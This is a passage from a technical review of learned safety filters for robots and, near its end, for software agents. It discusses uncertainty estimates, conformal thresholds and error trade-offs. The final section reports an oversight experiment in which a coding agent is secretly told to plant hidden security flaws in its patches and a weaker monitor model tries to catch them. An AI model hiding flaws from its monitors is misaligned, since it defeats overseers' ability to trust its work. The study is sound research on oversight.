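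UNISafe learned to avoid a hazard without any record of it because it treats everything outside the data as dangerous, and in this test the hazard did lie outside the data. The result is therefore consistent with the argument about the two corridors with identical records. When the researchers placed the obstacle in the middle of the map, the area beyond the map's edge was also unrecorded, but it was safe. To avoid false alarms there, they used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty. That position came from outside the records, and a robot in a kitchen would not have such information.

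For a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, and the researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative critic, recorded data only | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
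| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, score that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe prevented about half of the failures. A simpler score that doesn't separate missing data from randomness prevented slightly more, but more than a quarter of its runs were left unfinished. Conservative training did worse than the original filter. A version that also used imagined runs failed in 41% of its runs, the same rate as with no filter. The researchers conclude that pessimism can't replace identifying which states are unsafe.

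UNISafe had a larger drawback with a task policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations. It lowered the failure rate from 44% to 15% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 28%. The original filter made this policy slightly less safe than it was with no filter.

Seo and colleagues also trained a task policy offline with a penalty proportional to the disagreement score, which lowered the reward for uncertain actions but did not rule them out. This policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26%, but a third of the runs were then unfinished.

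A real robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recorded runs, including 90 failures. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. With the original filter, which they had made stricter for a fair comparison, 82% of the replays failed, compared with 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe intervenes in time on this tower, where the blocks were always arranged the same way. The test doesn't show whether the arm can finish the task with UNISafe, because the replayed actions would not have completed it anyway.

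### When the ensemble is confidently wrong

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that in Dreamer, the type of world model that UNISafe uses, disagreement between the networks detects uncertainty about a single step but does not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long imagined run. Imagined runs drift toward regions with plenty of data, where the networks agree again, while the prediction moves further from reality. If UNISafe missed the car's jump out of the rectangle, disagreement at later steps would not reveal the error either.

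The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction for a single step. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car one and a half times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold and did not noticeably differ inside and outside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. The networks agreed because the camera images and steering commands were familiar and all of them had learned the old speed. This is an example, in a working system, of the case in the last row of the critics' table.

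*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes another filter, which adjusts its switching threshold when the critic's score turns out higher than the training target calculated one step later. On a simulated car task, it was safer than a filter with a fixed threshold. In the slippery zone, however, the score and the target both came from training in the same wrong world model, so they matched for several steps. The threshold did not adapt, and this car crashed as well.

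### Measuring the error instead of predicting it

In Cao and Bansal's own filter, the world model predicts the next latent state at each step. When the next camera image arrives, the encoder infers the latent state from it, and the distance between the two states is the prediction error. The filter allows for a similar error in its next prediction. It finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within a certain radius of that prediction and bases its decision on that value.

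Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, and the value can fall by 0.3 for each unit of distance from that state. With a radius of 0.5, the worst value is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.15 that Cao and Bansal use in simulation. With a radius of 1.5, the worst value is −0.05, so the fallback policy takes over.

The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which needs no assumption that future errors resemble past ones. The filter sets the radius at the (1 − α) quantile of the errors so far, then updates α after every step:

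α_next = α + λ(α_target − m)

Here m is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α_target = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error outside the radius lowers α by 0.04, and an error inside it raises α by 0.01. Starting from α = 0.2, a single error outside the radius moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Four errors inside it return α to 0.2, so in the long run about one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search close to plausible states. The filter starts at this limit because it has no past errors yet.

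The researchers prove that with high probability, the share of steps in which the error exceeds the limited radius is at most

α_target + α_run + (max{α_target, 1 − α_target} + λ)/(λT)

T is the number of steps, and α_run is a tolerance that Cao and Bansal choose when they calibrate the upper limit on held-out runs. They used 0.25 on their real robot. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second (T = 150), the bound is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.56, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%, so more than half of the errors could exceed the radius without violating the theorem. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee, and that its calibration may not hold when the filter makes the robot perform recoveries that are missing from the held-out runs.

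In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the method had the fewest failures of the filters tested. When the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the length of the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures. However, it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback policy. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often.

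In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, while the other two rescued hardly any. With images two thirds of a second old, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The search roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still fast enough for this robot.

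### What each signal can detect

UNISafe can stop an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it. Cao and Bansal's filter has to observe an error first, so it works only if smaller errors come before the dangerous one. In the corridor, a world model trained on careful runs might predict every step up to cell 3 perfectly, then wrongly predict that a step forward leaves the robot where it is. The radius would already have shrunk to almost nothing, and the robot would fall before the filter observed an error.

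| Situation | Disagreement between networks | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar action | High before the action, unless the networks agree by chance | High only after the action |
| Familiar scene, changed physics | Often low | High after the first wrong prediction |
| Random outcome with many records | Low, as intended | High whenever the outcome is surprising |

The last row describes a weakness of using observed errors to measure missing data. In the tomato experiment, the error jumped when the tomato bounced in the dustpan, although chaotic bouncing doesn't mean that the model lacks data. Being more cautious there may still be sensible, but more training would not remove the error. The encoder also uses the world model's prediction when it interprets an image, so the two latent states are not completely independent. Since the two signals fail in different situations,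 a filter could use both, but Cao and Bansal did not test this.

### Using uncertainty to reduce caution

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that a conservative critic like the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced raises its scores so evenly that the policy can no longer use them to find the direction away from danger. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) predicts the total future cost of an action and applies its pessimism mainly to records where its predictions are uncertain.

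USC needs only one network. For each record in a training batch, it calculates how strongly the score depends on weights that the batch leaves poorly determined:

u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g

The vector g contains the slopes of this record's score with respect to the network's weights, and the sum runs over the whole batch. δ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If the network has a single weight, the record's slope is 1 and δ = 1, then a record with no similar ones in the batch has u = 1/2, while one of nine similar records has u = 1/10. The strength of the pessimism is log(1 + u), doubled if the record's predicted cost is above the batch average. Before any doubling, the rare record gets a strength of about 0.41 and the common one about 0.10.

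According to the description, this pessimism raises the cost estimates of alternative actions. But the loss in both published versions has the opposite sign, which would lower those estimates and raise the estimate for the recorded action. Either the formula contains a misprint or the method works differently from its description.

Bethell and colleagues then reduce the uncertainty with a step they call refinement. They select the most uncertain records and train the critic toward a weighted average of the costs of their nearest neighbours, limiting how far each update can change its predictions. If one neighbour has a cost of 0 at a distance of 1 and another has a cost of 0.8 at a distance of 3, the new target is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Refinement relies on the same smoothness assumption, which could do harm near a cliff. The first fall recorded in the corridor would be an unusual record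 with harmless neighbours, so refinement would pull its score down.

The paper tests USC on six simulated tasks. The abstract claims about 40% fewer safety violations, but the comparison is with an algorithm that has no safety mechanism. In the tasks where a car must press buttons, USC's average cost during training was 8% higher than the conservative critic's in the easier version and 3% lower in the harder one. The other headline figure, an 83% smaller error in the direction and steepness of the predicted cost, comes from one task and compares USC with an ordinary critic.

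After training, the researchers ran each policy ten times per task. The table shows the four car tasks:

| Task | Cost limit | Cost, ordinary critic | Cost, conservative critic | Cost, USC | Task success, ordinary | Task success, conservative | Task success, USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
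| CarButton1 | 5 | 0 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 0 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

USC completed every task, which supports the claim that it reduces excessive caution. But it exceeded the cost limit in three of the four tasks, by a factor of four in CarGoal2. Costs varied so much between runs that most of the differences from the conservative critic could be due to chance. Only the ordinary critic, which had no deliberate pessimism, stopped the car from pressing buttons.

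*UNIQ*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the same idea to offline learning for reward. It uses an ensemble with conformal calibration to be less cautious in states with plenty of data and more cautious where data is scarce.

### Avoiding uncertain actions and seeking them out

UNISafe steers the robot away from uncertain transitions, so the robot never collects the data that would make them certain. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the reverse for future work, which is to reward a robot for reaching uncertain situations so that its world model improves. They also varied the amount of data in the task with the obstacle in the middle, adding random runs, some of which hit the obstacle, to 1,000 careful ones. Accuracy here is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the critic classified correctly:

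| Random runs added | Accuracy without uncertainty | Accuracy with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

Estimating uncertainty helped a great deal when there was little data, but it made no difference with 500 random runs. With those runs, both critics were more accurate than UNISafe had been with less data. The runs included collisions in the simulator, and 6.7% of the recorded states were inside the obstacle.

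Avoiding uncertainty is appropriate when a failure would be serious and nobody can step in, or when the robot will not learn from the result, as with a frozen critic. Seeking uncertainty makes sense when engineers will retrain the critic or the world model on the new data, and either a failure would do little harm or a fallback policy can recover from every plausible outcome. Failures in a simulator do little harm, and safe-set expansion is meant to ensure that the fallback policy can recover. Li and Kooij's cost limit and the boundary exploration of Roknilamouki and colleagues are compromises in which the robot seeks information, but only up to a chosen level of cost or uncertainty.

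The same disagreement score can serve as a reward while a person supervises data collection and as a limit once the robot works alone. Like conservative training, however, it treats staying in cell 3 and stepping off the edge the same if both are equally unfamiliar.

A robot that seeks information also has to ignore randomness. If it were rewarded for observed prediction error, it would keep returning to the icy cell, where random outcomes keep that error high. Every attempt there risks a fall, and attempts after the first few hundred add almost no new information.

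## How safety, coverage and task performance trade off

A safety filter that makes no mistakes lets a robot perform as well, in the long run, as the best policy that never fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for perfect filters. The definition of a perfect filter uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action taken in this set is safe if every state it might lead to is also in the set. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

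The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and that every training run starts inside the set. The robot then never fails during training, whatever its task policy proposes. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter on, if its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the learned policy's reward is within ε of the best possible with the filter on, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's reward.

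In the proof, the filter is part of the environment. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so finding the best proposal is equivalent to finding the best safe action. In the corridor, a perfect filter would replace only the step forward from cell 3. The task policy could still go to cell 3, stay there and collect the full reward.

Suppose instead that the filter also blocks staying at cell 3. More training won't recover the lost reward, because the robot can never take that action. If the filter allows the step forward, the robot can fall. But wrongly blocking an action doesn't reduce long-run reward if the best safe policy doesn't need that action. So if the learning algorithm converges, any lasting loss compared with the best safe policy must come from the filter's errors, not from filtering itself. The robot still loses any extra reward it earned by breaking the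 rules, and the theorem doesn't cover how fast it learns.

Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with two filters that shared a learned fallback policy. One filter used a learned critic's score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. With the critic, it had some violations, but fewer than with either of two methods without a filter. The researchers attribute the critic's violations to the network's errors. In one task, driving fast around a circle inside a wall, the critic also led to a lower final reward. In the other, the rewards were nearly the same.

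This comparison supports the theorem, because the filters differed in how accurately they judged the same fallback policy. But the accurate filter could run the simulator ahead of time, and a physical robot would need a good model of its surroundings to do the same. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy.

The theorem lets the task policy learn without information about the filter, but a policy trained this way may perform poorly in a new environment. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a four-legged robot to navigate with a filter that checks whether a prescribed stopping manoeuvre would avoid collisions. During training, the task policy also received gradients that described how the filter would change its actions. Replacing these with gradients that ignored the filter's corrections reduced success in a very different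 environment from 61.4% to 6.2%. The filter was designed by hand, so this result is not evidence about a learned critic's coverage.

### Choosing the threshold

A real critic misses some dangerous actions and blocks some safe ones, and its threshold shifts the balance between these errors. Suppose a task policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. A critic that stops 90% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones misses 5 dangerous actions and blocks 95 safe ones. It stops 140 actions in total, so 68% of its interventions are unnecessary.

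Five missed dangers in 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.5% per step. If each step independently carries that chance, the chance of at least one missed danger in a run of 200 steps is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The table compares this critic with a stricter one and with the same critic on a more careful task policy:

| Situation | Dangers missed per 1,000 | Safe actions stopped per 1,000 | Unnecessary interventions | Chance of a miss in 200 steps |
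|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous proposals, catches 90%, stops 10% of the rest | 5 | 95 | 68% | 63% |
| 50 dangerous proposals, catches 98%, stops 30% of the rest | 1 | 285 | 85% | 18% |
| 5 dangerous proposals, catches 90%, stops 10% of the rest | 0.5 | 99.5 | 96% | 10% |

On its own, the share of unnecessary interventions is therefore a poor measure of a critic. It rises to 96% in the last row only because the task policy proposes fewer dangerous actions, and that run is still much safer than the one in the first row.

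Long runs require very low error rates. To keep the chance of a miss in 200 steps below 1%, the miss rate per step has to be about 0.005%. If 5% of proposed actions are dangerous, the critic must catch 99.9% of them. But real errors are not independent. A critic that approves the step off the edge in the corridor will approve it on every visit to cell 3, though this does no harm if the robot never goes there. Engineers therefore have to measure failures over whole runs as well as errors per action.

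A stricter threshold reduces performance less when the robot has another way to complete its task. At its stricter threshold, SQRL's navigating agent could still reach the goal by a longer route, but the bag robot had no such alternative and stalled in 62% of trials with a switching filter. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for their critic and chose 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other, even though both tasks used the same car.

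### Failures in training against safety afterwards

A learner with no prior knowledge and only a yes-or-no failure signal can't learn where the danger is without sometimes failing. In the two corridors with identical records, the learner has to step into cell 4 to find out whether it is a drop.

A learner can still limit its number of failures. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) first studies a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and observes whether each one causes damage. If no damage is acceptable, the learner can drop an action the first time it causes any. This eventually removes every unsafe action after one failure each, and never removes a safe one. An action that causes damage one time in twenty takes 20 tries on average to detect.

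If some risk is acceptable, a single failure no longer proves that an action is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues instead run a statistical test until the evidence against an action is strong enough to discard it. Suppose a failure rate above 5% is unacceptable and a rate of 1% or less is fine. If the engineers accept a 10% chance of wrongly discarding a safe action, the researchers' bound allows an average of about 57 tries of each unsafe action. Reducing that chance to 1% raises the bound to about 113 tries. Fewer false alarms therefore require more exposure to danger during learning. The test gives no guarantee for actions with failure rates between 1% and 5%.

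The result also extends to environments where damage may appear several steps after the action that caused it. The bound on the time needed to find every unsafe action then grows with that delay and with the number of state-action pairs. The bound assumes that the learner can try any pair at will, which is easy in a simulator but not with a robot that has to walk to each state.

Bounds like these do not help when a single failure is unacceptable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions is arbitrarily good, the other is arbitrarily bad, and the learner can only guess between them without further information.

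A learner that can safely do nothing doesn't have to guess, but it may miss out on a harmless action. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a learner observes a situation and either abstains or acts. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can earn an arbitrarily negative reward. Suppose every situation over 100 rounds is equally unfamiliar, and acting is either always worth 1 or always worth −99. A learner that always abstains loses 100 points if acting was safe, and one that acts even once loses 99 points if it wasn't. If both cases are equally likely, the learner loses about 50 points on average either way. More rounds don't help if the situations become proportionally more unfamiliar.

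The paper's algorithm therefore acts only when a situation is close enough to familiar ones and its records do not already show that acting is harmful. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average loss per round falls toward zero. This guarantee requires that similar situations have similar rewards. It also weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, so it is of little use for a robot that works from camera images.

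Liaw and Plaut sort earlier theoretical work by the assumption that makes safe learning possible. Some methods are given the safety rule in advance, and some let the learner ask a mentor for help. Others have a fallback action that satisfies the rule by a known margin, and assume that any single step can do only limited harm. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) combines a policy known to be safe with a restricted class of possible safety functions, and its learner can request a safe-or-unsafe label for a state-action pair. To keep the robot safe, somebody has to supply that label without trying the action. All of these methods still need information about danger, and their assumptions specify who provides it.

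Many methods accept failures early in training in return for safety later. The method in *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) can guarantee safety only after the robot has learned the measure, although using the unfinished estimate already reduced failures greatly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures of their conservative critic mainly to the network's errors, and suggest starting with tasks where safety is easier to achieve.

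Data with failures can also make the critic more accurate, as adding random runs did in UNISafe's test. Whether the failures are worth it depends on where they happen. A fair comparison between methods also has to count failures during pretraining and data collection.

### Dividing the replay buffer

A replay buffer has a fixed size, so storing more dangerous, task or fallback transitions leaves less room for the other two kinds. Suppose that out of every 21 scores that matter, 16 are for task actions, four for fallback actions and one for a dangerous action. Suppose also that the critic's mean squared error on each kind of action is inversely proportional to the number of records of that kind. The average error is then smallest when the numbers of task, fallback and dangerous records are in the ratio 4:2:1, the square roots of 16, 4 and 1. A buffer of 70,000 transitions should therefore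 hold 10,000 dangerous ones, three times as many as it would if records were divided in proportion to the scores.

If an error on a dangerous action matters four times as much as any other error, the best number of dangerous transitions rises to 17,500. These extra transitions take space from the other two kinds, so the critic becomes less accurate on ordinary task actions and may block more of them. A neural network learns from all the records together, so these exact numbers would not apply to it. But the example shows why the best mix may be neither equal shares nor the frequencies seen in operation.

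A buffer can also lose its examples of failure over time, because it usually discards the oldest transitions first. Oh and colleagues trained their fallback policy for 2 million steps with a buffer of 200,000 transitions. If the oldest were discarded first, only the last tenth of the training data would remain at the end. By then, a successful fallback policy causes few failures, so the critic might gradually forget dangers it learned about early on. Storing failures separately avoids this, but it leaves less space for recent data and changes how often failures appear in the data a risk critic learns from.

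The experiments described earlier, which left out fallback runs, task runs or unsafe data, suggest that a critic needs all three. None of them varied the proportions of all three while keeping the buffer size fixed, so they don't show which mixture is best or whether the same mixture would suit different robots.

### One task policy or several

An exact critic works with any task policy. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers would have to compute a perfect filter only once, as long as the robot's physics and the definition of failure stay the same. But a learned critic also needs coverage of the actions each new policy proposes.

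The mixed runs that Nakamura and colleagues use for LatentCBF make good use of limited data if the task policy stays the same. Splitting the same number of records among four unrelated task policies would leave a quarter as many for each. If the critic's typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, it would double for each policy. The error would increase less if the policies often took similar actions.

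The critic's target stays valid for every task policy that a switching filter might supervise if its next action comes from the fallback policy, but not if it comes from the old task policy.

### Testing a critic beyond its data

The most direct test is to force a single deviation in a simulator, as in data collection, but with an action that is rare or absent in the training data. If the robot fails after an action that the critic approved, the critic has missed a danger. Choosing the actions independently of the critic matters because an active filter would block many of the actions that could reveal a false alarm.

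The result also depends on which fallback policy takes over. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use this kind of test on ReGuard, a safety filter for language models that steer a simulated car. To measure how accurately ReGuard judges proposed actions, they allow an action and then let ReGuard's own fallback policy try to keep the car safe. To measure excessive caution, they check whether the best available fallback policy could have kept it safe. If an action fails the first test but passes the second, engineers should improve the fallback policy instead of retraining the critic to allow the action.

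ReGuard approved 99% of the safe actions but also 44% of the dangerous ones. The researchers conclude that it overestimates its recovery policy's ability. If those rates held for the 1,000 proposals in the earlier example, ReGuard would block about 10 safe actions and approve 22 of the 50 dangerous ones. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because approving all 1,000 actions would be 95% accurate.

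Engineers should also report missed dangers and false alarms separately for actions at different distances from the training data. A simple measure of distance is how far a state-action pair is from its nearest recorded neighbour, although this depends on the choice of units or latent representation. If a critic misses 1% of 900 dangerous actions near the data and 50% of 100 dangerous actions far from it, its overall miss rate is 5.9%. That is far too low an estimate for a task policy that mostly proposes actions far from the data.

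Such a breakdown needs many trials. If a critic catches all of 300 independently chosen dangerous actions, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such actions. If only one deviation in twenty is dangerous, they need about 6,000 trials to find 300 dangerous ones in each range of distances. This is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely on a physical robot. The simulator also has to predict the outcomes of unfamiliar actions accurately, so a world model trained on the critic's own data is not an independent check.

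Finally, engineers can run the filter with a task policy that had no part in training the critic. This tests whether the filter can cope with new proposals and with the states they lead to. Published studies report parts of this programme:

| Filter | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | Proposed actions, followed by its own recovery policy | Missed 44% of dangers |
| ReGuard | The same filter on three language models of increasing size | Higher success rate than the other guardrails with every model |
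| FAITH | A new task policy on the same task, trained through the finished filter | About as good as the original policy |
| First bag-robot filter | Simulated car, compared with a numerical solution | Wrongly scored 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe |
| UNISafe | Simulated car, hazard absent from the recordings | Missed 5% of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 7% of safe ones |

None of these results separates the two error rates by distance from the training data. The tests on new task policies are also fairly easy. FAITH's second policy had the same task and learned with the filter on, so it could adapt to the filter's mistakes. A harder test would use a policy trained without the filter on another task.

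Tests in new environments change the physics or the obstacles as well as the actions. Cinun and Hu's filter succeeded on 73.3% and 76.7% of attempts on two real navigation maps, and outperformed two recent methods in unseen simulations. The percentages are success rates for the whole robot, so they don't show how often the filter misjudged an action.

### From robots to software agents

Most of the evidence on safety critics comes from simulated robots that walk, drive, balance or handle objects. The physical experiments mainly use robot arms in laboratories for tasks such as lifting a bag or pulling a block from a tower. The studies of cars and industrial plants discussed here used simulators. A little evidence also comes from software agents, programs that use a language model to take a series of actions.

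ReGuard is the closest equivalent to a robot's safety critic. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with a discounted margin recursion, using text descriptions of the situation as input. The distance to failure is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in the driving task, and the user's budget minus the cart total in a shopping task. The model learns both a critic and a recovery policy, so it can suggest a safer action where an ordinary guardrail would only refuse.

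The recovery policy on its own reached the driving goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a policy with access to the car's exact position. A monitor trained only to predict an immediate collision was much less useful. Even with a strong recovery policy, it hardly improved success because it often intervened too late.

In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to keep the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. Without special training, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and ReGuard's own model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few for a reliable comparison.

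In a third task, ReGuard gave driving advice to another language model that played a human driver. It intervened in 62% of steps and reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. But the researchers supplied the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so this task tested its ability to phrase advice persuasively more than its ability to find a safe action. All three tasks relied on simulators that provided clear safety signals, which Pandya and colleagues say are still lacking for many software agents.

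Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the caution of a filter while a coding agent works. They don't train a critic. For each of 300 real software problems, the agent writes three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half of the cases, the researchers secretly instruct it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten calls to a weaker language model score each patch, and a penalty measures how far those scores differ from the scores of the simplest patch, which is always free of planted flaws. The system picks the patch with the highest value of

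effort − λ × penalty

After each problem, it learns whether the chosen patch contained a planted flaw and updates its caution:

λ_next = max{0, λ + 0.3 (flaw − target rate)}

Here "flaw" is 1 if the patch contained one and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5%, one flawed patch raises λ by 0.285, and each clean patch lowers it by 0.015 until it reaches 0. It therefore takes 19 clean patches to undo the effect of one flawed patch. The results show the trade-off directly:

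| Setting | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the flaw rate close to the target, but at low targets it solved barely more tasks than the simplest patches did. A perfect filter could have used the most thorough patch in the 45% of cases where it was clean, and the intermediate patch in the rest. Some performance was therefore probably lost because the weaker model could not tell clean patches from flawed ones, which is consistent with the theorem for perfect filters.

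In a text adventure game, the same method produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%. With the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as an agent without oversight, which had a violation rate of 21.5%. In this game, the safer choices often happened to be good for the task too.

The method guarantees a limit on the average violation rate over time, whatever situations the agent meets. This guarantee assumes that the agent can always choose a harmless default action and that the system eventually learns whether each chosen action did harm. Like the learner with a yes-or-no failure signal, the method adjusts its caution by observing failures. At the 5% target, it accepted 15 flawed patches among the 300. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because even one may be unacceptable.
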